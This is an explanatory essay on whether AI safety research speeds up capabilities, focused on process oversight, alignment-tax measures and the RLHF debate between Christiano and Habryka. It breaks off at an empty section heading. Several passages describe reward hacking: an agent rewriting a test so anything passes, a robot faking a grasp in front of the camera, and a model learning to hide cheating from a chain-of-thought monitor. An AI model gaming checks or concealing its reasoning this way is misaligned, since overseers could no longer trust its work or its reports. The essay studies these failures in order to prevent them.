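# Do safety research and capability research help or hinder each other? The case of process oversight

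## What the dispute is about and what overseeing a process means

AI safety research aims to make AI systems less likely to cause harm, and capability research aims to make them able to do more. Some techniques, such as process oversight, do both. Process oversight means judging how a model reaches its final answer, not just whether that answer is right. People can do this by rewarding the model's reasoning steps, approving its plans or reading its reasoning. Ought, a research non-profit, argued for the idea in 2022, largely on safety grounds. *Let's Verify Step by Step*, an OpenAI paper by Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), reported that one version of it also gave better results in mathematics, and called this a "negative alignment tax".

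People disagree about whether to develop safety techniques that also make models better. The argument for developing them is that companies in a race will use a safety technique that improves their models and may well skip one that doesn't. The argument for holding back is that the systems that worry safety researchers most are more capable than today's, so a technique that speeds up capability may bring those systems sooner and add more danger than it removes.

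Safety researchers mostly reject a blanket ban on safety work that might advance capabilities. *The case for a negative alignment tax*, an essay from September 2024, reports a survey of more than a hundred grant-funded researchers in alignment, the part of safety research concerned with what AI systems aim at. About 70 percent disagreed that alignment research should not be done if it has some chance of advancing capabilities, and about 65 percent disagreed that the two goals are mutually exclusive. Respondents had expected their colleagues to be more hostile to capability work than they were. But such a ban would be extreme, and rejecting it doesn't commit anyone to a view on which overlapping projects are worth doing.

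### Telling safety research from capability research

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) presents an economic model of how an AI company divides its computing power. It defines capability research as training stronger models and testing better methods, and safety research as making those models less likely to cause harm. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) divides safety research into robustness (withstanding attacks and unusual situations), monitoring (spotting hazards), alignment (making the model itself less hazardous) and systemic safety (reducing risks from the wider setting, such as malicious use). It uses "general capabilities" to mean things like accuracy on typical tasks, reasoning, and making sequences of decisions.

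Another way to distinguish safety research from capability research is by what a researcher has to show. According to *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), mainstream AI research shows what a system can do, while alignment research has to show what a system cannot be made to do. A score of 99.9 percent on a benchmark is a success by the mainstream standard, but safety research is concerned with the other 0.1 percent.

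None of this sorts actual projects very well, which had become a practical problem by 2026. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026), by the head of Anthropic, a leading AI company, called for slower capability progress so that risk prevention has time to keep up. A month earlier, the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* had suggested rules that could, for instance, make companies spend at least 70 percent of their computing power on serving outside customers and 25 percent on safety research. The group expected regulators to find the boundary between safety and capability research very hard to police, since most research "will probably be a mixture of safety and capabilities", so it proposed that companies publish the safety work instead of having officials classify it. In its projections, the group assumed that the safety share would advance capabilities as much as an extra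 5 percent of computing power spent on them directly. The rules left only 5 percent for capability research, so this would double the effective amount, though nobody has measured the effect. Gan finds that, among the rules modelled, fixing the safety share in advance does little harm unless safety work also advances capability.

Hendrycks and Mazeika call this kind of side effect a *capability externality*, a gain in general capability that comes along with safety research. Suppose model A scores 60 on some safety measure and 60 on general capability. One researcher turns it into model B, with 70 for safety and still 60 for capability. Another turns it into model C, with 70 for both. B is clearly an improvement, but C is harder to judge, because a more intelligent model may avoid more mistakes and may also do more damage when its aims are bad or someone misuses it. Work on truthfulness shows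 how easily a project meant to produce a model like B can produce one like C. A model can become more truthful by being more accurate, by being better calibrated (its confidence matches how often it is right) or by being more honest, and accuracy is a general capability. Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend that safety researchers work on calibration and honesty, and report a capability measure next to every safety measure.

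They also want safety to improve more than it would have through capability progress alone. More accurate image classifiers, for example, are usually better at noticing anomalous inputs too, so a method that improves anomaly detection only by raising accuracy follows the existing trend. If a method improves anomaly detection more than the trend predicts, it has produced *differential progress*, meaning progress that improves safety more than it improves capability. The EA Forum's *Differential progress* traces the phrase to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who proposed speeding up technologies that reduce risk and slowing down those that increase it, instead of slowing technology as a whole. *Differential technology development* (2022) uses low-emission energy as an example of how the order in which technologies arrive affects how much harm is done.

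A fair complaint about scoring research on two axes is that it hides too much. *Deconfusing “Capabilities vs. Alignment”* breaks down the worry that interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, might speed up capabilities. One question is whether this means small improvements to existing designs or the discovery of a new kind of design. Another is how much faster capabilities would move than if nobody had published the work. These questions have different answers and different consequences for what researchers should publish.

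### Three meanings of the alignment tax

People usually argue about the overlap between safety and capability research in terms of an *alignment tax*. LessWrong's *Alignment Tax* defines it as the extra resources or lost performance involved in making sure an AI system is aligned, compared with building an unaligned alternative. The extra resources may be developer time or computing power. The performance loss can range from none, which leaves no reason to release an unaligned system, to total. A negative tax means that the aligned system performs better than the unaligned one.

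*Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, by Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, divides the tax into lost performance, money and effort spent on development, and delay before release. Lost performance can be measured in computing power. If an aligned model has to write two answers and keep the better one to match a single answer from the unaligned model, the tax is 100 percent. Leike thought that even 10 percent might be prohibitive in a competitive market, which is why a negative tax sounds appealing.

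How good the news is depends on what "alignment tax" means. A reader's comment under *The case for a negative alignment tax* distinguished three quantities that often go by that name. Two concern building transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to change society as much as the industrial revolution did, and the third concerns AI in general, including today's chatbots.

- The *design gap* is the difference in difficulty between the nearest safe transformative AI and the nearest dangerous one.
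- The *expected premium* is how much harder the transformative AI that people are likely to build becomes, on average, if it has to be safe.
- The *usefulness cost* is the average amount that alignment work takes away from how capable or useful AI is.

The design gap and the expected premium can differ. Suppose the nearest dangerous design needs 100 units of research effort and the nearest safe one needs 150, so the design gap is 50. If developers have an 80 percent chance of building the dangerous design and a 20 percent chance of building the safe one, the expected effort is 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 150 = 110. The safe design needs 150, so the expected premium is 40.

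Now suppose a company finds an alignment technique that takes its current chatbot from completing 60 of every 100 tasks to completing 66. The usefulness cost is minus 6 tasks, a negative tax. The better chatbot also helps with research and takes 10 units of effort off every route to transformative AI, so the dangerous design now needs 90 units instead of 100, and the safe one 140 instead of 150. The design gap is still 50, and the expected premium is still 40 (140 minus an average of 100). To narrow the gap, the technique would have to shorten the safe route by more than it shortens the dangerous one.

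The essay's reply accepted the distinction but expressed the hope that such techniques would change what people choose to build, because anyone who wanted the most capable system would have to adopt them. In the example, if the odds flip so that developers have an 80 percent chance of building the safe design, the expected effort rises to 0.2 × 90 + 0.8 × 140 = 130 and the expected premium drops to 10, while the design gap stays at 50. This benefit depends on the technique that improves today's chatbot also being part of what makes the later system safe. If the technique stops working before then, the odds don't flip, but the faster progress remains.

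Another commenter objected to the baseline. If the company could have spent the same money on ordinary capability research and gained 12 tasks instead of 6, the technique leaves it 6 tasks worse off, and the tax is positive. Anyone who claims that a method has a negative tax therefore needs to specify which kind of tax they mean and what the developer would have done otherwise.

### Grading one solution two ways

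Process oversight relies partly on the *chain of thought*, the reasoning text that a language model writes before it answers or acts. The model writes this text a fragment at a time, and each fragment influences the ones that follow, which helps with problems that take several steps. The text may not record everything that influenced the answer.

In *reinforcement learning*, a model makes many attempts, each attempt receives a number called the reward, and the training procedure adjusts the model to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Because the adjustment depends only on the score, training also strengthens attempts that score well without doing what the developers wanted, and the result is *reward hacking*.

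A *reward model* is a second model that supplies the score. It learns from examples graded by people or an automatic check, then predicts the grades of new ones. An outcome reward model (ORM) scores a whole solution, while a process reward model (PRM) scores each step. Developers can use either kind to train the original model with reinforcement learning, or they can skip this training, have the original model write many solutions and keep the one with the highest score.

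Lightman and colleagues illustrate step grading with a school algebra problem. The denominator of a fraction is 7 less than 3 times the numerator, and the fraction equals 2/5. The task is to find the numerator, which is 14, since 14/35 is 2/5. The table compares a sound solution with two invented faulty ones, with each new mistake in bold.

| Step | Sound solution | One mistake | Two mistakes that cancel |
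|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Numerator x, denominator 3x − 7 | Same | Same |
| 2 | x/(3x − 7) = 2/5 | Same | Same |
| 3 | 5x = 2(3x − 7) | Same | Same |
| 4 | 5x = 6x − 14 | **5x = 6x − 7** | **5x = 6x + 14** |
| 5 | −x = −14 | −x = −7 | −x = 14 |
| 6 | x = 14 | x = 7 | **x = 14** |
| Grade from the answer alone | Right | Wrong | Right |
| Grade from the steps | All steps right | Wrong at step 4 | Wrong at step 4 |

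*Outcome supervision*, which gives feedback only on the final result, passes the first and third solutions and fails the second, without showing where the second went wrong. The third is a worse problem for a trainer because the solver makes sign errors in steps 4 and 6 and still gets full marks. A reward model trained on such grades learns to rate that solution as good.

*Process supervision* gives feedback on each step of a solution. Lightman and colleagues asked people to mark steps positive, negative or neutral. A neutral step might, for example, be technically valid but a poor suggestion. They used the labels only up to the first wrong step, so the second sign error in the third solution would go unlabelled. Their process reward model (PRM) estimates the probability that each step is correct and multiplies the estimates. If it gave every correct step 0.98 and every wrong one 0.05, the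 sound solution would score about 0.89 and the one with cancelling mistakes about 0.002, although both end in 14.

Researchers measure the problem in the third column as *trace error*, which is the share of correct-answer solutions that contain at least one wrong step. Here two solutions reach 14 and one of them has a wrong step, so the trace error is 50 percent.

Two sign errors that happen to cancel out are harmless in a homework problem. The safety worry is that a model that can do more than algebra, if it is also graded only on its results, might get a good result by cheating without anyone noticing. Grading the steps costs more, though. A computer can check whether an answer equals 14 at almost no cost, while Lightman and colleagues had to pay people to read the working.

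### Three forms of process oversight

Suppose a coding agent, a model that writes and runs software, is asked to fix a program that fails an automatic test. It can repair the program or rewrite the test so that anything passes. If the reward depends only on whether the test passes, both approaches earn the same reward.

Under process supervision, a grader scores the agent's steps, and a step like "change the test" gets a low score. These scores give training more information than a pass or fail result, which is one way this form of oversight could raise capability. It could also lower capability if graders mark down good steps they don't understand.

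In *approval-based training*, an overseer judges whether each action the agent proposes looks like a good idea before the agent takes it, and that judgment is the entire reward. If the agent rewrites the test so that the program passes, it gets no reward beyond what the overseer already gave the proposal. It also gets no extra reward when a scheme succeeds ten actions later, which removes a motive for elaborate cheating. But the agent also loses the reward for clever, honest plans whose merit the overseer cannot see in advance, so this method probably reduces capability by an amount that depends on the overseer's foresight.

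A developer can also leave the reward as it is and have a person or another model read the chain of thought. If the agent writes that rewriting the test would be easier, the monitor raises an alarm, but the alarm doesn't affect the reward. Penalising the sentence might teach the agent to stop cheating, or only to stop writing the sentence. This form of oversight depends on *monitorability*, which is how well an overseer can tell what a model is doing from its actions, outputs and reasoning. Monitoring doesn't train the model, so any effect on capability has to come from the expense of running the monitor and from the designs and training methods a developer gives up to keep the reasoning readable. The AI Futures Project lists not training against the chain of thought among options that are safer but more expensive.

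A developer cannot freely combine these forms of process oversight, because process supervision puts training pressure on the reasoning text, and a monitor is most useful when that text has been under no such pressure. A good result for one form is therefore weak evidence about the others, for both safety and capability.

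## The quarrel over human feedback, 2017 to 2023

Before process oversight became a test case, safety researchers had much the same argument about *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), which trains a model towards outputs that people rate highly. A team at OpenAI developed RLHF between 2017 and 2020 as alignment work. In November 2022 the company released ChatGPT, a chatbot trained with RLHF, and the technique became the usual precedent in arguments about safety research that also helps companies sell AI.

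### From a backflip to ChatGPT

Many goals are easier to recognise than to write down. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained simulated robots and Atari game players without giving them a score. A person watched two short clips of an agent's behaviour and picked the better one. A reward model learned to predict these choices, and reinforcement learning then trained the agent to earn a high predicted reward. People had to give feedback on less than 1 percent of the agent's interactions with its environment, so human oversight took little enough time to be practical.

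OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a simulated robot that learned to do a backflip from about 900 choices by a person, who took less than an hour to make them. The team also spent two hours writing a reward by hand, which produced a less elegant flip. OpenAI presented the method as a step towards safe AI, on the grounds that a simple stand-in for a complicated goal can lead to dangerous behaviour. DeepMind's *Learning through human feedback* placed the project within a collaboration on technical AI safety. But the method also improved capability from the start. OpenAI found that agents sometimes did better with human feedback than with the environment's own reward, because the person had shaped the reward better than the programmer had. In an early case of reward hacking, a robot whose task was to grasp an object put its hand between the object and the camera, so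 that it only appeared to be grasping it.

Paul Christiano, the first author, was mainly interested in harder problems, such as training a model on tasks that people can't judge unaided. All the solutions he had in mind involved learning from a small supply of expensive human judgments. Most of the machine-learning researchers he talked to before 2017 thought that was impractical, and he worked on RLHF partly to show that it could be done in practice.

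*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) extended the method to language by applying it to GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. After training on 5,000 human comparisons, the model wrote continuations of a text that people preferred to the original model's 86 percent of the time. It did less well at summarizing. With 60,000 human judgments, it learned mostly to copy whole sentences from the article, perhaps because raters used copying as a quick sign of accuracy.

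In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) then used RLHF on GPT-3, a much larger model that OpenAI was already selling to developers. About 40 contractors wrote example answers for GPT-3 to imitate, then ranked several answers to the same request to provide the human feedback for RLHF. OpenAI called the result InstructGPT. Contractors preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

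OpenAI released ChatGPT within the year. OpenAI (2022) trained it with the same methods as InstructGPT, but added conversations in which human trainers played both the user and the assistant. It credited RLHF with large reductions in harmful and untruthful outputs. Analysts at UBS estimated that ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users by January 2023, two months after its launch, which made it the fastest-growing consumer application on record.

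### Early measurements of the tax

Researchers began measuring the alignment tax before ChatGPT existed. Their figures are out of date because the models they tested are long obsolete, but those figures shaped how large a tax people later expected.

In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) tested a much simpler method than RLHF. They put fourteen sample conversations with a polite, helpful and accurate assistant before each request. On two tests of Python programming, the added text made small models worse and models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters better. On Lambada, which tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage, it lowered scores slightly at every size, though changes in formatting affected scores far more. The results suggested that the alignment tax might shrink or even turn negative as models grew,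 but Askell and colleagues warned that stronger interventions could still reduce performance. They also acknowledged that some of their findings could help people improve capabilities without regard for safety.

RLHF did have an alignment tax. The table shows the scores of Ouyang and colleagues' largest models on four public tests, with a few worked examples in each prompt. Higher scores are better, and each test has its own scale.

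| Test | Original GPT-3 | Imitating example answers | RLHF | RLHF with original training text mixed in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD v2 (reading comprehension) | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP (reading with arithmetic) | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French to English translation | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a plausible ending) | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

The last column shows the effect of a change to the training procedure. In simplified form, the procedure maximised

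reward − β × drift + γ × fit to ordinary text.

Drift measures how far the model has moved from the version that imitated example answers, and the last term measures how well the model still predicts the kind of text GPT-3 was originally trained on. Plain RLHF sets the last term's weight, γ, to zero, and Ouyang and colleagues reduced the performance losses by raising it. Penalising drift more heavily worked less well. Even raising β to 100 times its usual value didn't fully restore the scores, and it reduced the reward. But mixing in the original text doubled the training time, so reducing the performance losses took more computing power.

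The repair was less complete when the prompt contained no worked examples. Plain RLHF then lowered the DROP score from 27.5 to 13.1, and the repair raised it only to 15.2. Imitating example answers without any reinforcement learning also lowered the score, from 27.5 to 15.8, so a developer who chose imitation over RLHF would still have lost performance. Plain RLHF did improve some scores. With worked examples, it raised the score on RTE, a test of whether a passage supports a conclusion, from 61 to 71 percent.

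Ouyang and colleagues called RLHF a "low-tax alignment technique". The final training of the largest InstructGPT model took less than 2 percent as much computing as training GPT-3. On customers' requests, RLHF also made the model much more useful: contractors preferred it to the original GPT-3 of the same size 85 percent of the time. Classification and question answering, which academic tests tend to measure, made up only about 18 percent of those requests. The team concluded that, for customers' tasks, spending more on alignment was a better use of money than training larger models.

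### Christiano's defence

By January 2023 some safety researchers thought RLHF had done more harm than good. Christiano, who had left OpenAI two years earlier, published a defence of his work on RLHF.

Christiano's first argument was that basic solutions have to come before harder ones. The simplest plausible way to align a model is to have people judge its actions and train it to do what they judge to be good. He expected simple versions to run into problems, because people can't always tell what an action will lead to, and because a system might behave well only until it is powerful enough to do otherwise. But it is hard to study those failures, or to persuade other researchers that they matter, while models still fail in mundane ways that a basic method would fix. More ambitious proposals, such as having two models debate in front of a human judge, also need a reward learned from expensive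 human judgments, so building RLHF meant building a part that they would need.

On the harm, Christiano thought that others would have built RLHF anyway. In his view, it added little to companies' income at the time, since training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well. It would matter more as models improved, but that would also make it more certain that somebody would develop it for commercial reasons. He also argued that safety researchers' accidental contribution to capabilities should usually be a small part of total progress, because they are a small fraction of the people working on AI, they aren't trying to speed it up, and each extra person adds less to a crowded field. He allowed that the details of a particular case could show otherwise.

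He also argued that holding back would create an *overhang*, a stock of easy gains that somebody later takes quickly. Suppose models start at 50 points and gain 10 points a year, and RLHF adds 15 points whenever a developer applies it. If developers use it from the start, the yearly scores are 65, 75, 85 and 95. If they avoid it until the last year, the scores are 50, 60, 70 and 95. Capability is lower in the meantime, but it then jumps by 25 points in one year instead of 10, which gives everyone less time to react.

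Christiano thought the same would happen with money. If safety researchers held down spending on AI, spending would later grow faster from a lower base, and he preferred a world where the training run that produces transformative AI costs $10 billion to one where it costs $1 billion. He also expected most of the useful safety work to come once researchers had systems close to being dangerous, so he thought a delay long before that point was less valuable. He estimated that these effects cancel most of the benefit of slowing progress by avoiding RLHF. He used similar reasoning about language-model agents later that year.

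Another complaint was that RLHF covers up problems by teaching models to look good. Christiano agreed that some bad outputs look fine, but pointed out that researchers can still train models without RLHF, or with a deliberately weak overseer whose mistakes a stronger one can catch. He thought that companies without RLHF would patch the same problems with cruder methods rather than look for deeper solutions. He didn't defend all work on RLHF as alignment research, and wrote that each project needs its own argument that it addresses an important failure.

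In a footnote he added later, Christiano made what he called wild guesses about how much his work on RLHF and early language models from 2017 to 2020 had accelerated AI. He thought it probably put him among the 100 people who had accelerated AI the most, but not among the top ten. He estimated that he had sped up progress by a few tenths of a percent during those years and perhaps brought powerful AI forward by a few days.

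### Habryka's reply

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, objected in the comments. He thought RLHF was almost the only substantial difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and that it had removed a commercial bottleneck. Earlier chatbots, he argued, had failed largely because companies couldn't stop them from saying embarrassing things, and RLHF gave developers finer control than hand-written examples could. ChatGPT had then set off a race between Google and Microsoft and raised OpenAI's value. Habryka estimated its effect as equivalent to roughly $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities.

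He also did not accept that others would have done the same. He knew of no other capabilities-focused laboratory that had set up its own RLHF training between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, a period he gave as a year and a half but which was nearly two and a half years. Anthropic had done so, but many of its staff came from OpenAI.

Christiano answered that ChatGPT succeeded mainly because it was easy to use. OpenAI had trained it to talk directly to the public instead of serving developers, and had made it available to far more people. The public hadn't noticed how good GPT-3 was, or how much models had improved since. Jan Leike, who was leading alignment work at OpenAI, gave a similar account in an interview. He said that the same basic models had been available to developers for almost a year, and that ChatGPT was better aligned with what people wanted and easier to reach. Christiano thought that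 training on good example dialogues alone would have had a very similar effect. He also thought that the people who built ChatGPT would have found RLHF or something equally good without him. Habryka replied that their leader, John Schulman, was himself partly motivated by safety.

Christiano argued that the gap between what models could do and what people believed they could do was bound to close soon, probably when OpenAI released GPT-4, which came out less than four months after ChatGPT. If he was right, the launch of ChatGPT brought the race forward by months at most. But OpenAI also trained GPT-4 with RLHF, so his argument covers only the effect of launching ChatGPT and doesn't show what would have happened without the technique.

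The two men ended up closer on the numbers than they began. Christiano had thought it unreasonable to say that ChatGPT added $10 billion to investment in AI, until he saw how broadly Habryka defined that investment. Habryka put the total for 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion. On his definition, ChatGPT had added 2 to 5 percent, which Christiano could accept. Christiano estimated that the release had brought forward artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work people can, by one to four weeks. Habryka estimated 8 to 16 weeks, because he expected the new money to go more directly towards that goal than most AI spending does, and because he saw some chance of a much larger effect on the race.

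Neither range is comparable with Christiano's "few days", because his guess covered his own work up to 2020, while the ranges estimate the effect of releasing ChatGPT. Habryka attributed at least half of ChatGPT's impact to RLHF, so on his figures RLHF's share would be at least four to eight weeks.

### How much RLHF added to imitation

Christiano's claim that imitation works nearly as well as RLHF is the part of the dispute that experiments can test most directly. The best comparison available at the time, by Ouyang and colleagues, counts against it. Contractors preferred the largest RLHF model about 73 percent of the time over an equally large model that only imitated example answers. But the RLHF model had also benefited from the contractors' rankings, and a company without RLHF could have used that labour to write more and better examples.

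Christiano relied on a different pair, two versions of GPT-3.5 that OpenAI sold to developers. One was trained to imitate outputs that people rated highly, and the other was trained with RLHF. In the side-by-side comparisons he had seen, the difference was real but modest. Other commenters pointed out that the two might also differ in their training data. They added that average quality on ordinary requests is weak evidence of how a model behaves when users try to provoke it, which is what a company worries about before a launch.

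A cruder test came in February 2023, when Microsoft's new Bing chatbot became hostile to some users. Habryka took this as evidence that a chatbot without RLHF wasn't commercially viable. He relied on an outsider's guess that Microsoft had skipped RLHF. Others replied that the chatbot repeated itself in ways that earlier models without RLHF didn't, which suggested careless training. None of these comparisons isolates the effect of RLHF. Together they make it likely that the technique added more than Christiano allowed, especially in preventing bad answers, but they don't show that ChatGPT would have failed without it.

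### Would it have happened anyway?

One commenter noticed that Christiano's argument seemed to undermine itself, because if others would have built RLHF anyway, his work did neither harm nor good. Christiano replied that most work in science and engineering matters because it makes things happen sooner. That is reasonable, but anyone who counts the early arrival of RLHF as a benefit to safety also has to count it as a harm wherever it led to earlier products.

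The years of experience that safety researchers gain by building RLHF early don't have to equal the years by which chatbots arrive sooner, though. Suppose that safety researchers build RLHF in 2017 and that models first become good enough to sell as chatbots in 2022. If commercial researchers would otherwise have built RLHF by 2021, safety researchers gain four years of experience with it and the first chatbots arrive no earlier. If commercial researchers would have needed until 2024, safety researchers gain seven years, but chatbots that depend on RLHF arrive two years early. Christiano had something like the first case in mind. He wrote that his team worked on RLHF before it mattered commercially and that others would have done so once it did.

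This favours RLHF only if safety researchers used the extra years well, and Christiano conceded that most of the follow-up research hadn't worked well on GPT-3 and seemed to have started working only with later models. He had expected methods such as debate to give interesting results on one of the smaller versions of GPT-3, and was wrong by about two orders of magnitude. He considered this the most compelling argument against the value of his work, since safety researchers could have waited for others to build RLHF and spent the time on methods that suited small models. The early start still gave people practical experience and showed that learning from human judgments was affordable, but it gave them much less of a lead on the harder problems, which were the reason for starting early.

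The other condition is that commercial researchers would have had RLHF ready in time. Earlier work shows that people would have had the idea without Christiano's team. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) cites work on human feedback from 2009 and on comparisons between behaviours from 2012, and Ziegler and colleagues list earlier uses of human ratings to train translation and dialogue systems. They also note that Böhm and colleagues were training a summariser with a learned human reward at the same time, but this is weaker evidence because it came two years after the 2017 paper. None of this work shows that a company would have paid for dozens of contractors and the engineering to apply the method to a model the size of GPT-3, which is the step that mattered commercially.

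Better evidence would have to come from a company with no link to the original group. Its internal plans or budgets from before November 2022 could show whether it was already building RLHF, or had considered it and decided it wasn't worth the money. Habryka asked for this kind of evidence when he said he wanted to see RLHF teams that didn't descend from Christiano's circle. How fast competitors adopted RLHF after ChatGPT is much less informative, because copying a proven product is easier than investing in an unproven one.

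RLHF fits the overhang argument well in one respect. It took less than 2 percent of the computing that went into GPT-3, so a developer could have added it late and had the gain at once. ChatGPT looks like the release of an overhang, since the public discovered in a few weeks what developers had been able to use for months. But an overhang is only as large as the gain that people hold back. If imitation works nearly as well as RLHF, as Christiano believed, then avoiding RLHF would have slowed progress very little and left little gain for later. If RLHF was a bottleneck, both the delay and the later jump would have been larger.

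Even then, the jump might not cancel the whole delay. A company can add RLHF to a finished model in weeks, but it can't build the data centres that investors would have funded two years earlier that quickly. Some of the $10 billion went, or would go, into things that take time to build, and the part of the delay that depends on them would have lasted. The overhang argument is therefore stronger for techniques that a developer can quickly apply to an existing model than for the investment that follows a successful product, which was Habryka's main concern.

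## The case that readable steps serve both aims, 2022 to 2023

RLHF rewards a model for outputs that people like, and people can't always tell a good output from one that only looks good. In April 2022 Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun, of the non-profit Ought, argued that developers should judge the work behind an output instead. Ought's *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* gives most of the credit for its ideas to Christiano and to Jon Uesato, then at DeepMind. Stuhlmüller and Byun thought that AI built from readable steps would be both safer and more useful for the tasks that matter most.

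### A spectrum from process to outcome

Ought placed machine-learning systems on a spectrum from outcome-based to process-based. Developers train an outcome-based system *end to end*, meaning that training adjusts all its parts at once to improve the final result. They build a process-based system from steps that people understand, and they check those steps directly. Most systems fall in between.

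Dividing a system into parts doesn't make it process-based. MuZero, a DeepMind program that plays Go, chess and shogi, has three networks, including one that looks like a model of how the game unfolds. But training adjusts all three together to predict which moves will lead to good results, so that network doesn't have to represent the game in a way a person could follow.

People rely on process when they can't judge by past results. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its parts and the plan for deploying them, although nobody had watched a very similar telescope do the same thing. Ought's own concern was the literature review. Someone who wants to know whether iron supplements would help or hurt them might:

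1. Work out exactly what the question is, including what kind of iron and what benefit.
2. Search for papers.
3. Check whether each paper answers the question for similar people, whether it is a randomised trial or a meta-analysis of trials, and whether its risk of bias is low enough.
4. Discard the papers that fail any check.
5. Summarise the rest, or loosen the question and search again if nothing is left.

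An outcome-based assistant could learn to write whatever answer readers rate most highly. Readers who don't know whether iron will help them are poor judges of that answer, but they can judge much more easily whether a paper describes a randomised trial.

*Factored cognition* means splitting a long task into short ones that each make sense on their own, so that people can demonstrate or grade each one. The designer can split the task in advance, or the system can split it as it works, since deciding how to split a task is itself a task. Stuhlmüller and Byun called splitting tasks the fundamental problem in building a process-based system. The method is of little use when a judgment depends on too many things at once to be split up.

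### Why the two benefits might converge

Their first claim was that process-based systems could be useful for more tasks than systems trained only on outcomes. Developers can't train a model on the results of thirty-year forecasts without waiting thirty years, and results are also slow to arrive in much of government policy, long-term planning and alignment research. Results come quickly and cheaply for keeping people watching videos, persuading them in short conversations or designing toxic molecules. If developers only know how to train on outcomes, AI will get good at these tasks well before the slower ones. Process-based systems could help with the slower tasks too, because people can judge the reasoning in a forecast before they know whether it came true.

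This is a claim about differential progress, but an unusual one because it treats some capability gains as the goal. Ought wanted AI to get better at forecasting and planning sooner than it otherwise would. The argument is weaker because the method is not limited to those uses. A company that learns to split a long policy question into steps can probably do the same with a long engineering project, including developing a more powerful model.

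The second claim was about reward hacking. A sufficiently capable system may find it easier to raise its score by tampering with sensors or corrupting institutions than by doing the job. In one of Ought's examples, developers train a business adviser on the company's returns, so it learns to choose whatever looks good in hindsight. A process-based adviser instead imitates decisions that a human supervisor, using AI tools to help examine them, considers good in advance, so it gains nothing from manipulating the figures later. Ought also hoped that short, separate steps would give a model fewer chances to hide knowledge or plans.

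A system can game step-by-step judgments too. One commenter in a later discussion of language-model agents compared an agent trained this way to a consultant who works for polite applause at the end of a presentation, rather than an owner who cares whether the business improves. The agent may learn to write steps that people rate highly and treat the user's goal as secondary. Another reader doubted that readable parts make a large system easier to understand. A program with thousands of lines of human-written steps may be harder to predict than a network trained for one known outcome.

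Ought expected the two benefits of process-based systems, usefulness and alignment, to become the same thing eventually. They looked like separate concerns in 2022 because AI systems weren't yet very good at gaming their scores. But if AI systems made most decisions and developers only knew how to train on outcomes, developers would face a choice. They could keep AI away from tasks whose results they couldn't measure properly, which gives up capability, or let powerful systems pursue a flawed score, which is misalignment. A working process-based system would avoid both problems, but it would only help if it were good enough for people to choose it over an outcome-based one.

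### What could push developers back to outcomes

Stuhlmüller and Byun weren't confident that it would be. They thought developers can almost always improve a system on any single measure by training it end to end. In the literature review, a developer might adjust the search and summary steps together so that readers rate the summaries more highly. The search step could then favour papers that make for a pleasing summary. It would still be labelled "find relevant papers", but that would no longer describe what it did.

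End-to-end training had already replaced more structured systems in computer vision and language processing, a precedent that also counted against process-based systems. DeepMind and OpenAI had better tools for training on outcomes than for collecting feedback on process, and Ought thought their researchers tended to prefer outcome-based methods even where these worked worse.

Stuhlmüller and Byun hoped that an advanced process-based system could protect its own structure. One part might propose changing some of the system's weights because the change improves results. Another part would examine the proposal and reject it if it would leave a component without a clear role. They conceded that this would work only within individual systems, and only if there is a fairly sharp distinction between components that have a clear role and those that don't.

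A reader asked why the people running such a system would install that rule when they'd be under pressure to improve the results, and suggested cost as a better reason to keep parts separate. A robotics company could train one general vision network and one general movement network, connected by a shared description of objects, and use the pair in many products. That incentive is more believable, but it only requires the parts to be reusable, which doesn't guarantee that a person can understand what goes on inside them.

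Ought thought it would probably be enough if most systems were largely process-based by the time of transformative AI, with small amounts of training on outcomes. It also thought that if early advanced systems caused trouble, people might switch to process-based ones for the most important uses, provided somebody had already worked out how to build them.

### Ought's test on research papers

Ought was already building Elicit, an AI research assistant, out of separate steps based on how people reason. In *Iterated Decomposition*, Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues (2023) tested whether developers could improve such a system by finding the steps that failed and splitting or rewriting them. They started with a simple program that picked the most relevant paragraph of a paper and asked a language model to answer a question from it.

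In one task, the program had to say whether a medical trial used a placebo and, if so, describe it. Accuracy rose from 71 to 98 percent on whether there was a placebo and from 25 to 65 percent on the description, though the description was tested on only 20 cases. Accuracy also rose from 53 to 70 percent on how well patients had kept to their treatment, and from 38 to 69 percent on questions about language-processing papers.

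The readable steps made the faults easy to find. In all 14 trials where the first program wrongly reported no placebo, the search step had missed the passage that most clearly stated there was one. The developers then added two ways of answering. One copied their own reasoning by listing the groups in the trial, describing each, and checking whether any of them received a placebo. The other asked about every paragraph separately and combined the answers. Almost all of the improvement came from asking about every paragraph. A simple keyword search got 94 percent of the yes-or-no answers right but scored only 10 percent on the descriptions.

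These are large gains in capability from a method that Ought promoted for safety. But they are weak evidence for Ought's first claim, because the developers always had the correct answers to compare with. Long-term forecasting would be a different test, because nobody has the answers. The gains also came mostly from helping the model use long documents, so a model that already does this well would gain less. Reppert and colleagues expected that, without better tools, outcome-based training would "eventually crush process supervision performance-wise".

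### Lanham's proposal to oversee reasoning

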